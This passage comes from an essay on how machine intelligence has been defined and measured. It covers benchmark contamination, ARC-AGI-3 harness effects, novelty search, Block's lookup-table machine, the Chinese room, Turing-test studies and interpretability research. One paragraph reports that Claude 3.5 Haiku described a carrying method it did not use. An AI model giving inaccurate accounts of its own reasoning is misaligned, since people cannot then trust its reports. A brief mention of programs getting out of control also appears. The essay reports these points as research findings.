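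Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions from memory. The score was therefore too high for a model that had seen the answer, as well as too low for one that wrote a good fix under the wrong name.

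OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but it published its examples, so anyone can check that the description doesn't mention `get_annotation`. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and has since audited that too. The success rate of leading models on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things. The score depends partly on how few moves the player needs, in keeping with Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning rather than skill. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, says people can solve all the games.

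To play such a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, and the best score with it was 99.9 per cent.

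The two figures also come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning at the maximum for both, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. With reasoning turned off, the model still scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

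Both scores are real, just as a man may be able to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in his head. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same simple conditions, and the other to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The scores mislead only when people compare a result from one harness with a result from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

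Definitions like Legg and Hutter's are awkward to apply because they score a policy, and the same model follows a different policy in each harness. It remembers different things in each one, and so makes different moves. To say how intelligent Astra is by such a definition, we first have to decide whether its memory is part of the agent or part of the equipment.

### Rewarding novelty in a maze

METR, OpenAI and ARC Prize used scores to judge finished work. A score can also guide the search for a solution, but it may do so badly even when the goal is clear. McCarthy worried about tests that give no credit for partial success, such as a lock that gives no sign when three digits are right. Giving partial credit for the wrong things can be even worse.

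Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied this with a simulated robot that must find its way through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the exit. A program evolves the networks by testing a population of 250, letting the highest scorers reproduce with random changes, and repeating this until a robot ends up within five units of the exit or the program has tested 250,000 robots.

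Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring the robots. The first rewarded a robot for ending up close to the exit. The second, which they called novelty search, rewarded it for ending up somewhere new:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is where the robot ended up, and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest places where other robots ended up, including some from earlier generations. The experiment used $k = 15$ and squared distance. Everything else was the same for both methods.

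In a fairly easy maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many tests. In the hard maze, a dead end leads close to the exit, and a robot has to go a long way in an unpromising direction to get out of the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 3, and picking robots at random solved it in 4. When closeness is rewarded, robots that enter the dead end score higher than those that set off on the right route, which therefore leave few descendants. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for entering the dead end once enough others have been there.

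The result has held up in later work. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison with 100 runs of each method. Novelty search solved the hard maze 93 times and two even harder ones 85 and 48 times, while rewarding closeness never solved either of the harder two. *BEACON* (2024) describes a newer kind of novelty search that solved a similarly misleading maze in every run. The effect also appears outside mazes. When Lehman and Stanley evolved two-legged walkers, those from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those rewarded for distance.

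However, novelty search depends heavily on what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could reach new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2.

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) tested how the choice of what counts as behaviour affects a search for novelty. In one experiment, the search had to move a point from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner. When novelty depended only on that point, the search took about 63,000 tests on average. When it also depended on three irrelevant points, 29 of 70 runs had not succeeded after two million tests, because the search could keep finding new arrangements of the irrelevant points. Kistemaker and Whiteson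 concluded that choosing what counts as behaviour requires knowing what affects success, and may be as hard as solving the original problem.

Lehman and Stanley had some of this knowledge. They recorded where each robot ended up, rather than, say, how often it turned left, because the task was to reach a place. They also used the exit to decide when to stop the search. So the experiments don't show that a search can do without a goal. The goal was easy to state and check, but closeness to the exit was a poor measure of progress. The length of the remaining route would have been a much better measure, but calculating it requires already knowing the way out.

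### The defence of imperfect measures

A supporter of early AI could accept all of this and still think the founders were right to insist on measurable goals. Even a poor measure of success lets a researcher check whether this year's program does better than last year's, which she can't do if she only hopes her machine will one day think and can't say what would count as thinking. OpenAI later found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024.

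The programmer's table supports this defence. With 100 attempts, she used her tests to choose a program that handled 81 per cent of requests, whereas a random choice would have handled 54 per cent. She would have been foolish to ignore the tests just because they were imperfect. A precise measure is also easier to correct than a vague idea. An engineer can point to the line in a test that requires the wrong name, and ARC Prize expects to replace its tests as models improve.

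This is a good reason to use scores, but a rising score may still mean only that systems are getting better at the test. In the table, the number of tests passed goes up in every row, so the programmer can't tell from it when to stop. She has to look at the programs or ask her customers. The engineers in OpenAI's audit did something similar when they judged a fix correct even though it had failed the tests. So did METR when it decided that extracting an answer did not count as solving the task.

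A strict operationalist could not make sense of these judgements, because if solving the problem just means passing the tests, no correct solution can fail them. People were able to improve the measures because they had some idea of the goal that they had not managed to put into the tests.

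## Whether behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent

The American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect test of a system's behaviour can't settle whether the system is intelligent. He defended psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could act alike in every possible circumstance even though only one is intelligent, which the behaviour assumption rules out.

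Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people. In this sense even a rather slow pupil is intelligent, but a calendar isn't.

### Repairing the definition

Block wanted to refute the best behavioural definition he could find, so he started with a crude one and repaired it. The crude definition is that being intelligent means passing the Turing test, which makes the test infallible. A brilliant woman who failed because she had a fever would not count as intelligent.

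The definition works better if it requires a disposition to pass the test rather than an actual pass. The woman with the fever then counts as intelligent because she would normally pass, and a program that once passed by luck does not. But the definition still depends on a human judge. A sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine because she recognises its machine-like style, and a gullible one might pass a machine with no intelligence.

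Whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible people are. Block's example of gullibility is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and ranks "father" above "everybody", so it answers "My father is afraid of everybody" with a reply about fathers. If it finds no key word, it goes back to something the person typed earlier or uses a stock reply. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

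Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. He doubted that anyone could define a sensible reply in purely behavioural terms, but he assumed it was possible for the sake of argument. Intelligence would then be the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually makes.

Defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly still leaves out intelligent people who aren't disposed to do so. A paralysed man can't type, and a prisoner may pretend to be stupid. Both have the capacity to reply sensibly, because the man would do so if his muscles worked, and the prisoner would if he had different motives. Block's final version of the definition therefore says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

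This version also avoids a standard objection to behavioural definitions of desire, which is that what people do also depends on their other beliefs and desires. Unusual motives can stop someone from replying sensibly without removing their ability to do so. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence without being intelligent. Block set out to describe an unintelligent machine that could do so.

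### Aunt Bertha's machine

Two people who take turns typing one sentence each can have only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there is a limit to how many letters anyone can type in that time. A very large team of programmers could pick out the conversations in which all the second speaker's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

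The machine then works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
3. The interrogator types another sentence.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues in the same way until the hour is up.

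The programmers could save a lot of space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with one stored reply to each remark the interrogator could make at each point. Either way, if somebody asks for a pun, the machine may produce a very good one, but one of the programmers thought of it, perhaps years earlier. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

His argument has five steps:

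1. By the final definition, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up its replies could have this capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the definition is false. The cruder definitions are false too, since the machine also satisfies them.
5. A person can have the same capacity and be intelligent. The difference must lie in how the person and the machine produce their replies, so psychologism is true.

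The programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, not only one hour. The same method would work for a machine that does more than type. If a robot's eyes take pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many series of pictures in an hour, and the programmers could store a suitable movement for each.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the basic idea back before Block's paper, to a volume that Shannon and McCarthy edited in 1956. They wrote that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit the usual concept of thinking. So two of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop had seen the difficulty by the year it took place.

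### Relayed chess moves and Martians

Most of the dispute about step 3 is over whether Block is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. People normally judge intelligence by what others say and do, and the machine does very well by that standard.

Block replies with a chess story, which a colleague told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Both games are brilliant. When people find out how he did it, they stop thinking he is a genius, without feeling that they have changed the meaning of "genius". Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same in conversation, by taking part in two Turing tests at once and sending each judge's messages to the other.

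A suspicious spectator could expose Jones by making him play one grandmaster at a time. That wouldn't work with Block's machine, because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The Jones example therefore shows that impressive behaviour can mislead people, but Block's machine is needed to show that even the full range of possible behaviour can mislead them.

Block answers the objection that every program owes its replies to its programmers. He agrees that programmers would have to make an intelligent machine, but they would do it by building in general ways of learning and solving problems, which the machine could use to find replies that none of them had thought of. Its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though she owes it to her parents. He adds in a note that his own machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic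 accident, rather than programmers, had produced its tapes, because it only searches a list. He says its processing lacks "richness" and admits that he can't say much about what richness is. But he doesn't need to say more to reject a definition of intelligence that his machine would meet, just as we wouldn't need a better definition of life to reject one that implied that paper clips are alive.

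Another complaint is that Block's view is chauvinist because it denies intelligence to anything that works differently from us. Block asks us to imagine that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish their articles, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be absurd to conclude that Martians aren't intelligent. His argument excludes one kind of processing without requiring any other in particular.

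*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This objection has some force against the typing machine. If the light in the room goes out and the interrogator asks what has just happened, the machine can only say something that Aunt Bertha might have said in some room or other, because its replies depend only on the typed text. But Block's robot also has stored responses to what it sees, so it would say that the light had gone out. A critic could not blame the robot's behaviour, because the programmers have made sure that nothing is wrong with it.

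### A list too long for the universe

Nobody could ever build the machine. Suppose that the interrogator makes 60 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. The tree then has

$$1{,}000^{60} = 10^{180}$$

branches, whereas the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom could store one branch, the programmers would run out of atoms after 26 remarks. Block himself considers a figure of $10^{1500}$ for the version that stores whole conversations.

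He replies that this doesn't matter, because a definition of intelligence is a claim about what intelligence is. If somebody defines a widow as a woman who wears black, we can refute the definition by imagining a woman in black whose husband is alive, without having to find one.

This is a good reply to philosophers who offer a behavioural definition as an analysis of the concept of intelligence. It is less effective against an engineer who claims only that, in our universe, anything that replies sensibly to everything will turn out to be intelligent. Block thought nobody had given a good reason to expect that claim to be useful in psychology. He also suggested that the machine might be physically possible. If matter is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a head. A machine that had to talk only as well as ordinary people, who get bored and stop listening, could manage with a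 much shorter list and a few of ELIZA's tricks.

Newell and Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. A defender of the behavioural definition could therefore add that a system must reply sensibly without one. Block points out that this is already a form of psychologism, because it sets a condition on the processing inside. The condition is also ambiguous, since some version of his machine might meet it if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while people might fail to meet it if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

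Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that a judge could expose any real machine of this kind without looking inside it. He starts by showing how a sample of replies can provide evidence of a general capacity. Suppose that someone throws 100 darts at random at a black board with a red patch, and 75 of them hit the patch. The patch very probably covers more than half of the board. Now suppose that a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks, and a judge tries $k$ series chosen at random. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of them is less than

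$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 when $k$ is 100, and about 1 in $10^{27}$ when $k$ is 1,000.

He then works out how much a machine would have to store to get this capacity by memorisation. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly $2^n$ different texts of $n$ characters. Shieber estimates generously that the universe can hold at most $10^{200}$ bits. Since $2^{670}$ is greater than that, a machine that relies on a list must fail once the conversation reaches about 670 characters, or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, 800 words would be enough to make the machine fail. He adds that, according to current physics, the surface area of a region limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides, so Block's tapes would not fit inside a head.

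The calculation assumes that judges choose their remarks at random. Real judges ask predictable questions, such as where people are from and what they do for a living, so a machine using a list of popular conversations might fool them for a while. But a judge who suspects a list can always ask something unusual, such as whether a heron could learn to fold a deckchair, which the list probably won't cover.

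A greater limitation is that Shieber has only shown how to rule out memorisation, and he acknowledges that another argument against the test might succeed. Block described a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body and works out which keys the person would press. It wouldn't need an enormous list, and Block suggested that it is arguably unintelligent too. Most people will be much less sure of this than they are about the list, and Shieber reports that Block later thought the suggestion went too far.

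So the behaviour assumption fails as an account of what intelligence is. But Block's machine gives very little reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that does well in a long conversation on any topic the judge chooses.

### The Chinese room

John Searle had published a better-known argument against behavioural tests a year before Block's, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a book of rules written in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

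According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the book and his notes. No single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

A defender can still say that memorising the rules would create a second mind in Searle's head, one that understands Chinese although he doesn't. If someone asked in Chinese where it grew up, the second mind might answer "Shanghai", while Searle, asked in English, would say "Denver".

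The robot reply is that the computer should control a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera would only send him more symbols. He could follow the rules for them without knowing they came from a camera.

Searle's argument is about understanding and applies to every possible program. Block's is about processing and applies only to very crude programs, so a better program could satisfy him. Block thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, but that a system is unintelligent if the causal relations among its states don't match those among our mental states.

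The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque showed in 2009 that much may depend on what is in the book. In his version, a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums. A book with the answer to every such problem would need $10^{200}$ entries, so it couldn't exist. A book short enough to exist would have to explain how to add up columns and carry digits, and by the time the man had memorised it he would know how to add. This reply is strong for arithmetic, because knowing how to add is little more than being able to follow a method that works. It is less clear that the same is true of understanding Chinese.

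### Cheap tricks

A program can work without either a complete list or a real method. In the 2013 lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque worried about cheap tricks, which produce the right answer often enough to impress people without using the knowledge the question is meant to test.

Hector Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anybody has written about this, so a program can't find the answer in a text. People think of a crocodile's short legs and the height of the hedges, and say no. But a program could also say no because it has found no record of a crocodile doing so, and assumes that anything it has no record of is false. It would be right about crocodiles for a bad reason, and the same assumption might lead it to say that gazelles can't run a steeplechase either.

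Levesque thought that the Turing test encourages tricks because it rewards deception. He preferred multiple-choice questions known as Winograd schemas. In one, the program reads that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of steel, and has to say whether "it" is the ball or the table. Changing "steel" to "styrofoam" changes the answer.

By 2019, language models were answering about 90 per cent of a standard set of these questions correctly. Either they had learned the common sense the questions are supposed to require, or they had found tricks Levesque hadn't thought of. There is some evidence of tricks. If a sentence says that lions ate zebras because "they" are predators, a program can choose the lions just because "lion" and "predator" often occur together, without working out who ate whom.

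A tester can often detect a trick by asking a slightly different question, such as one about the gazelle. So tricks, unlike Block's machine, don't refute the behaviour assumption. But they make it hard to tell from a few questions how a system would answer others, and Levesque's warning still holds for anyone who relies on a short test.

### Recent Turing tests

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed a three-party Turing test. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the set-up, which was close to the standard reading of Turing's game. The judges, who were psychology students and people recruited online, had five minutes to decide which of two hidden players was the person.

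Jones and Bergen gave some models a prompt telling them to play a particular character, a rather introverted young person who knows about internet culture and uses slang. Others got only basic instructions. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human:

| System | With the character (%) | Without the character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73 | 36 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56 | 38 |
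| GPT-4o | not tested | 21 |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23 |

If the judges had been unable to tell the model from the person, they would have picked the model as the person about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Block worried that human judges would make this kind of mistake. Oddly, ELIZA, which is some sixty years old, did slightly better than GPT-4o. Some judges apparently thought ELIZA was too unhelpful to be a modern AI.

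The large effect of the prompt fits Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities. GPT-4.5 wasn't disposed to pass for a person when it wasn't given a character to play, but it had the capacity, since a few paragraphs of instructions were enough to make it do so. However, a capacity to pass for human in five minutes of small talk is much narrower than a capacity to reply sensibly to anything.

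Other experiments had mixed results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against a model, somewhat better than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for the model. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This doesn't differ significantly from chance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a fairly useful ability to tell the model from a person.

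Researchers have also varied the tasks and the judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems, on tasks ranging from conversation to estimating colours. The study used 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes experiments in which people and GPT models both wrote and judged the answers. Such comparisons can help to separate how human an answer is from how error-prone a particular judge is.

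In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. They relied on Jones and Bergen's result and much other evidence, including success in mathematics and help with scientific research. Like Turing with his polite convention, they wanted to judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. Critics of language models, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, have long argued that the models approximate patterns in their training text and fail in unexpected ways on problems unlike anything in it.

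Part of this dispute is about how models behave on unfamiliar problems. People can test this, and both sides accept that failure would count against a model. The rest is about whether good performance could mislead us even if it continued on new problems. Chen and his co-authors have the better argument if they mean that behaviour is strong evidence of intelligence. But the comparison with other people doesn't show that we never need to look inside a machine, because a machine may have been trained on far more text than any person has read.

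### Calculating and remembering

LLaMa-3.1-405B can't have succeeded in its five-minute conversations by looking up whole conversations, as Block's machine does. It contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each make about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, less than $2^{43}$. By Shieber's reckoning, a complete list stored in that many bits could only cover conversations of about 43 characters, or nine words.

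A model that behaves intelligently could still be combining remembered fragments with tricks. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can investigate this directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer, Austin. But they found a pattern of internal activity that represents Texas, which the sentence doesn't mention. When they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was, at least in part, working out the answer in two steps by combining facts it remembered.

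The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the answer while another finds the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. The model also uses this entry in quite different situations, such as predicting the year of a journal volume from its number. People do something similar when they know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15 and use this in a longer sum. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

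Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) that other models do arithmetic with many small rules, rather than with memorised answers or one general method. Each rule favours answers of a certain kind, such as those within a certain range. A single rule looks like one of Levesque's cheap tricks, but enough of them together usually give the right answer.

In late 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire removed the parts of a model's weights that seemed to be used mainly for memorised material. The edited model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorised, and it became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it did about as well as before on several tests of logical reasoning. This suggests that models depend on memory much more for some tasks, including arithmetic, than for others.

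The evidence comes from a small number of models and fairly simple tasks, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their methods gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But remembering some facts doesn't make a system like Block's Aunt Bertha machine, which never has to combine anything. In the Dallas example, the model had to find the state before it could find the capital, which is a small example of the processing that Block's machine lacks.

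## Whether early AI left out beliefs and desires

Suppose a satnav sends a driver down a closed road and she arrives an hour late. Its map may be out of date, or somebody may have set it to prefer scenic routes. The delay is the same either way, but the cause determines whether she needs to update the map or change the setting. If a human guide had chosen that road, we would want to know whether he had a false belief about it or preferred the scenery.

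Critics complain that a definition of intelligence that counts only results leaves out this difference. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, has no term for what the agent believes or wants. The two satnavs would behave differently on other journeys, so their total scores might differ, but we could learn from the totals only that one did worse, not why.

Herbert Roitblat, who has written a book on general intelligence in machines, makes a similar charge against present-day research in TechTalks' *The science of (artificial) intelligence* (2023). He objects to the field's attachment to leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores on set problems. It reminds him of the behaviourism of the 1950s and 1960s, and he restates three behaviourist assumptions in modern terms:

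1. The science of AI is the science of how artificial systems behave, mainly in words.
2. We can describe and explain this behaviour without referring to anything else, and being intelligent just means acting intelligently.
3. Researchers should avoid mental words, or translate them into algorithms and benchmark scores.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that judging intelligence by behaviour leads people into a fallacy. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a successful chess program would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue then beat the world champion in 1997. Concluding that Deep Blue was therefore generally intelligent is like concluding that robots killed Abraham Lincoln because he would be dead if they had, and he is dead. Roitblat applies the point to benchmarks, where passing a test doesn't show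 whether a system used a general method or one that works only on that test.

Roitblat is right about the fallacy, but the comparison with behaviourism is less convincing. A coach can use a table of race times without denying that the runners have lungs. Roitblat says that leaderboards reflect the view that behaviour is "all there is, or at least all that matters", but only people who think behaviour is all there is have to accept his second assumption.

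One of the studies Roitblat criticises isn't behaviourist. This 2023 study claimed that a language model's internal activity encodes where places are on a map. Roitblat replies that web pages already give the distance from Omaha to Kalamazoo, so the model doesn't need a map. He may be right, but he and the researchers are disagreeing about what is inside the model, a question that would not have interested a behaviourist such as Skinner.

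### McCarthy and Hayes's definition

The charge doesn't fit some of the founders well. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) considered a "purely behavioural or black-box definition", which counts a machine as intelligent if it solves problems that require intelligence in people, or survives in an intellectually demanding environment. They found this definition vague and didn't try to improve it. They accepted that a machine would be intelligent if it could pass as human to a sophisticated observer for half an hour. But they thought that researchers who aimed at this would waste effort imitating superficial human traits, such as mistakes in arithmetic.

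By their own definition, an entity is intelligent if it

- has an adequate model of the world, which includes mathematics and an understanding of its own goals and other mental processes;
- is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from this model;
- can get more information from outside when it needs it; and
- can do what its goals demand, as far as its physical abilities permit.

McCarthy and Hayes expected an intelligent machine to answer questions such as what will happen if it does a certain thing, what another person wants, and whether it can work something out alone or has to ask. They imagined a program that stored its goals and its beliefs about the world as sentences in a logical language. The program would look for a plan it could prove would achieve a goal, and then carry it out.

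McCarthy and Hayes gave up the behaviour assumption and kept the goal assumption. They didn't claim to have refuted the black-box definition, and they admitted two risks in their own definition. People might be wrong to think that they use stored facts, and something might behave intelligently without being organised around them. They still thought programs that manipulate facts were the best bet. Somebody might also, they wrote, produce intelligence without understanding it, by letting programs mutate in a demanding environment and keeping the ones that did well. They thought this dangerous, because a program whose designer didn't understand it might get out of control.

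### A thermostat with three beliefs

Ten years later McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, gave reasons to talk about a program's beliefs. We could in principle predict everything a program does by simulating it from a complete listing, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and we usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment. A description in terms of beliefs is also easier to understand than the listing, and is probably closer to what the designer had in mind.

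McCarthy's most practical example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his program. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs something that isn't available. A technician can often test these guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside.

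McCarthy then had to say what makes such a description correct. A behavioural definition of belief refers to what a system does or might do, and a structural definition refers to its internal state. The simplest structural definition is a dictionary that translates one machine's physical states into beliefs. For a thermostat, an entry might be that when a metal strip bends to the left, the machine believes the room is too cold. This dictionary would be useless for a thermostat with an electronic sensor, or for a dog. He thought no single dictionary could cover every system that might have beliefs.

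His solution was to define belief by the standards that a good dictionary has to meet. He called this a second-order structural definition, because it is a way of judging definitions. The standards are roughly these:

- The beliefs should be fairly consistent, and should include the more obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- New beliefs should come from observation, from messages or from earlier beliefs, and the whole set shouldn't change too quickly.
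- The system should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, they should match its beliefs, unless we have reason to ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- The dictionary should use as few beliefs as it can while still accounting for the behaviour and the internal changes. A stone therefore has none.

A system believes something if every reasonably good dictionary assigns that belief to the system. McCarthy compared this to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker who finds a key that turns a long string of gibberish into a sensible letter hasn't proved that the key is the only one that would work, but in practice it almost always is.

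McCarthy attributes to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. The beliefs meet his standards because they are consistent, arise from observation and lead to suitable action. He doesn't attribute to it any opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or claim that it understands the concept of "too cold".

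McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he found the idea useful when his upstairs rooms got too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the hot water.

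McCarthy wanted to define mental qualities by the states of a machine, which he took Ryle to have ruled out. However, his standards put few limits on what those states have to be like. Block's machine might well meet them, because a dictionary can assign beliefs to places in a list. Good dictionaries may also disagree. Even for the thermostat, McCarthy offered an alternative with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and couldn't say which dictionary was better. These two are easy to reconcile, since anything that believes the room is at 60 degrees and should be at 70 presumably also believes that the room is too cold. Nobody has shown that dictionaries for a complicated program could be reconciled in this way.

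### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe a computer at the level of its circuits, its logical elements or its program, and each description leaves out most of the detail below it. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Newell proposed a level above the program. An agent described at this level has goals, knowledge and possible actions, connected by a law Newell called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action.

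Suppose Omar wants milk and knows that the shop shuts at six. We can predict that he will leave in time without knowing how his brain stores the closing time. In the same way, we can predict the answers of a program that knows the train times without knowing whether it stores them in a table or calculates them from a rule. McCarthy stated a similar principle in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article for general readers: "It will do what it thinks will achieve its goals."

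The principle leaves a lot undecided. If Omar also wants to watch a football match that ends at six, we can't use it to predict which he will choose. It also predicts too much. By this principle, a chess program that knows the rules and wants to win should always find the best move. Real programs don't, so we have to go back to the level of the program to predict their moves.

Newell defined an agent's knowledge as whatever we must ascribe to it for his principle of rationality to predict its behaviour. He also thought that symbols inside the system had to embody this knowledge, but a behaviourist like Ryle could accept most of what he says about the knowledge level itself. Newell plainly didn't leave out beliefs and desires, though it is less clear whether he treated them as more than a good way of predicting what a system will do.

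### Beliefs as parts of a program

Whether a machine "really" has beliefs depends on what beliefs are, and people in and around AI have held very different views about this. McCarthy's thermostat is one useful test of these views. Another is a chess program. The designer of a rival program told the American philosopher Daniel Dennett that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because opponents could usually chase the queen round the board, but nothing written in the program meant that the queen should come out early.

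A chess program might score a position by counting the squares its pieces can move to. After each player has moved the king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares, but if it goes to the edge of the board, it can then move to 13. The program will therefore tend to bring its queen out early, although it has no rule about queens.

Some programs do store beliefs and desires as separate items. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman described people as planners whose actions come directly from their intentions and only indirectly from their desires. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes how his theory influenced a family of computer systems. The Procedural Reasoning System was one of the earliest, and Anand Rao and others later developed the approach into a more practical system.

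Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, set out the cycle that such programs go through. For a robot that carries samples round a hospital, it might go like this:

1. The robot's sensors report that the lift is out of order and the battery is low.
2. The program revises its stored beliefs to fit the report, so it deletes the belief that the lift is working.
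3. It generates desires, such as taking a blood sample upstairs and recharging the battery. These may conflict.
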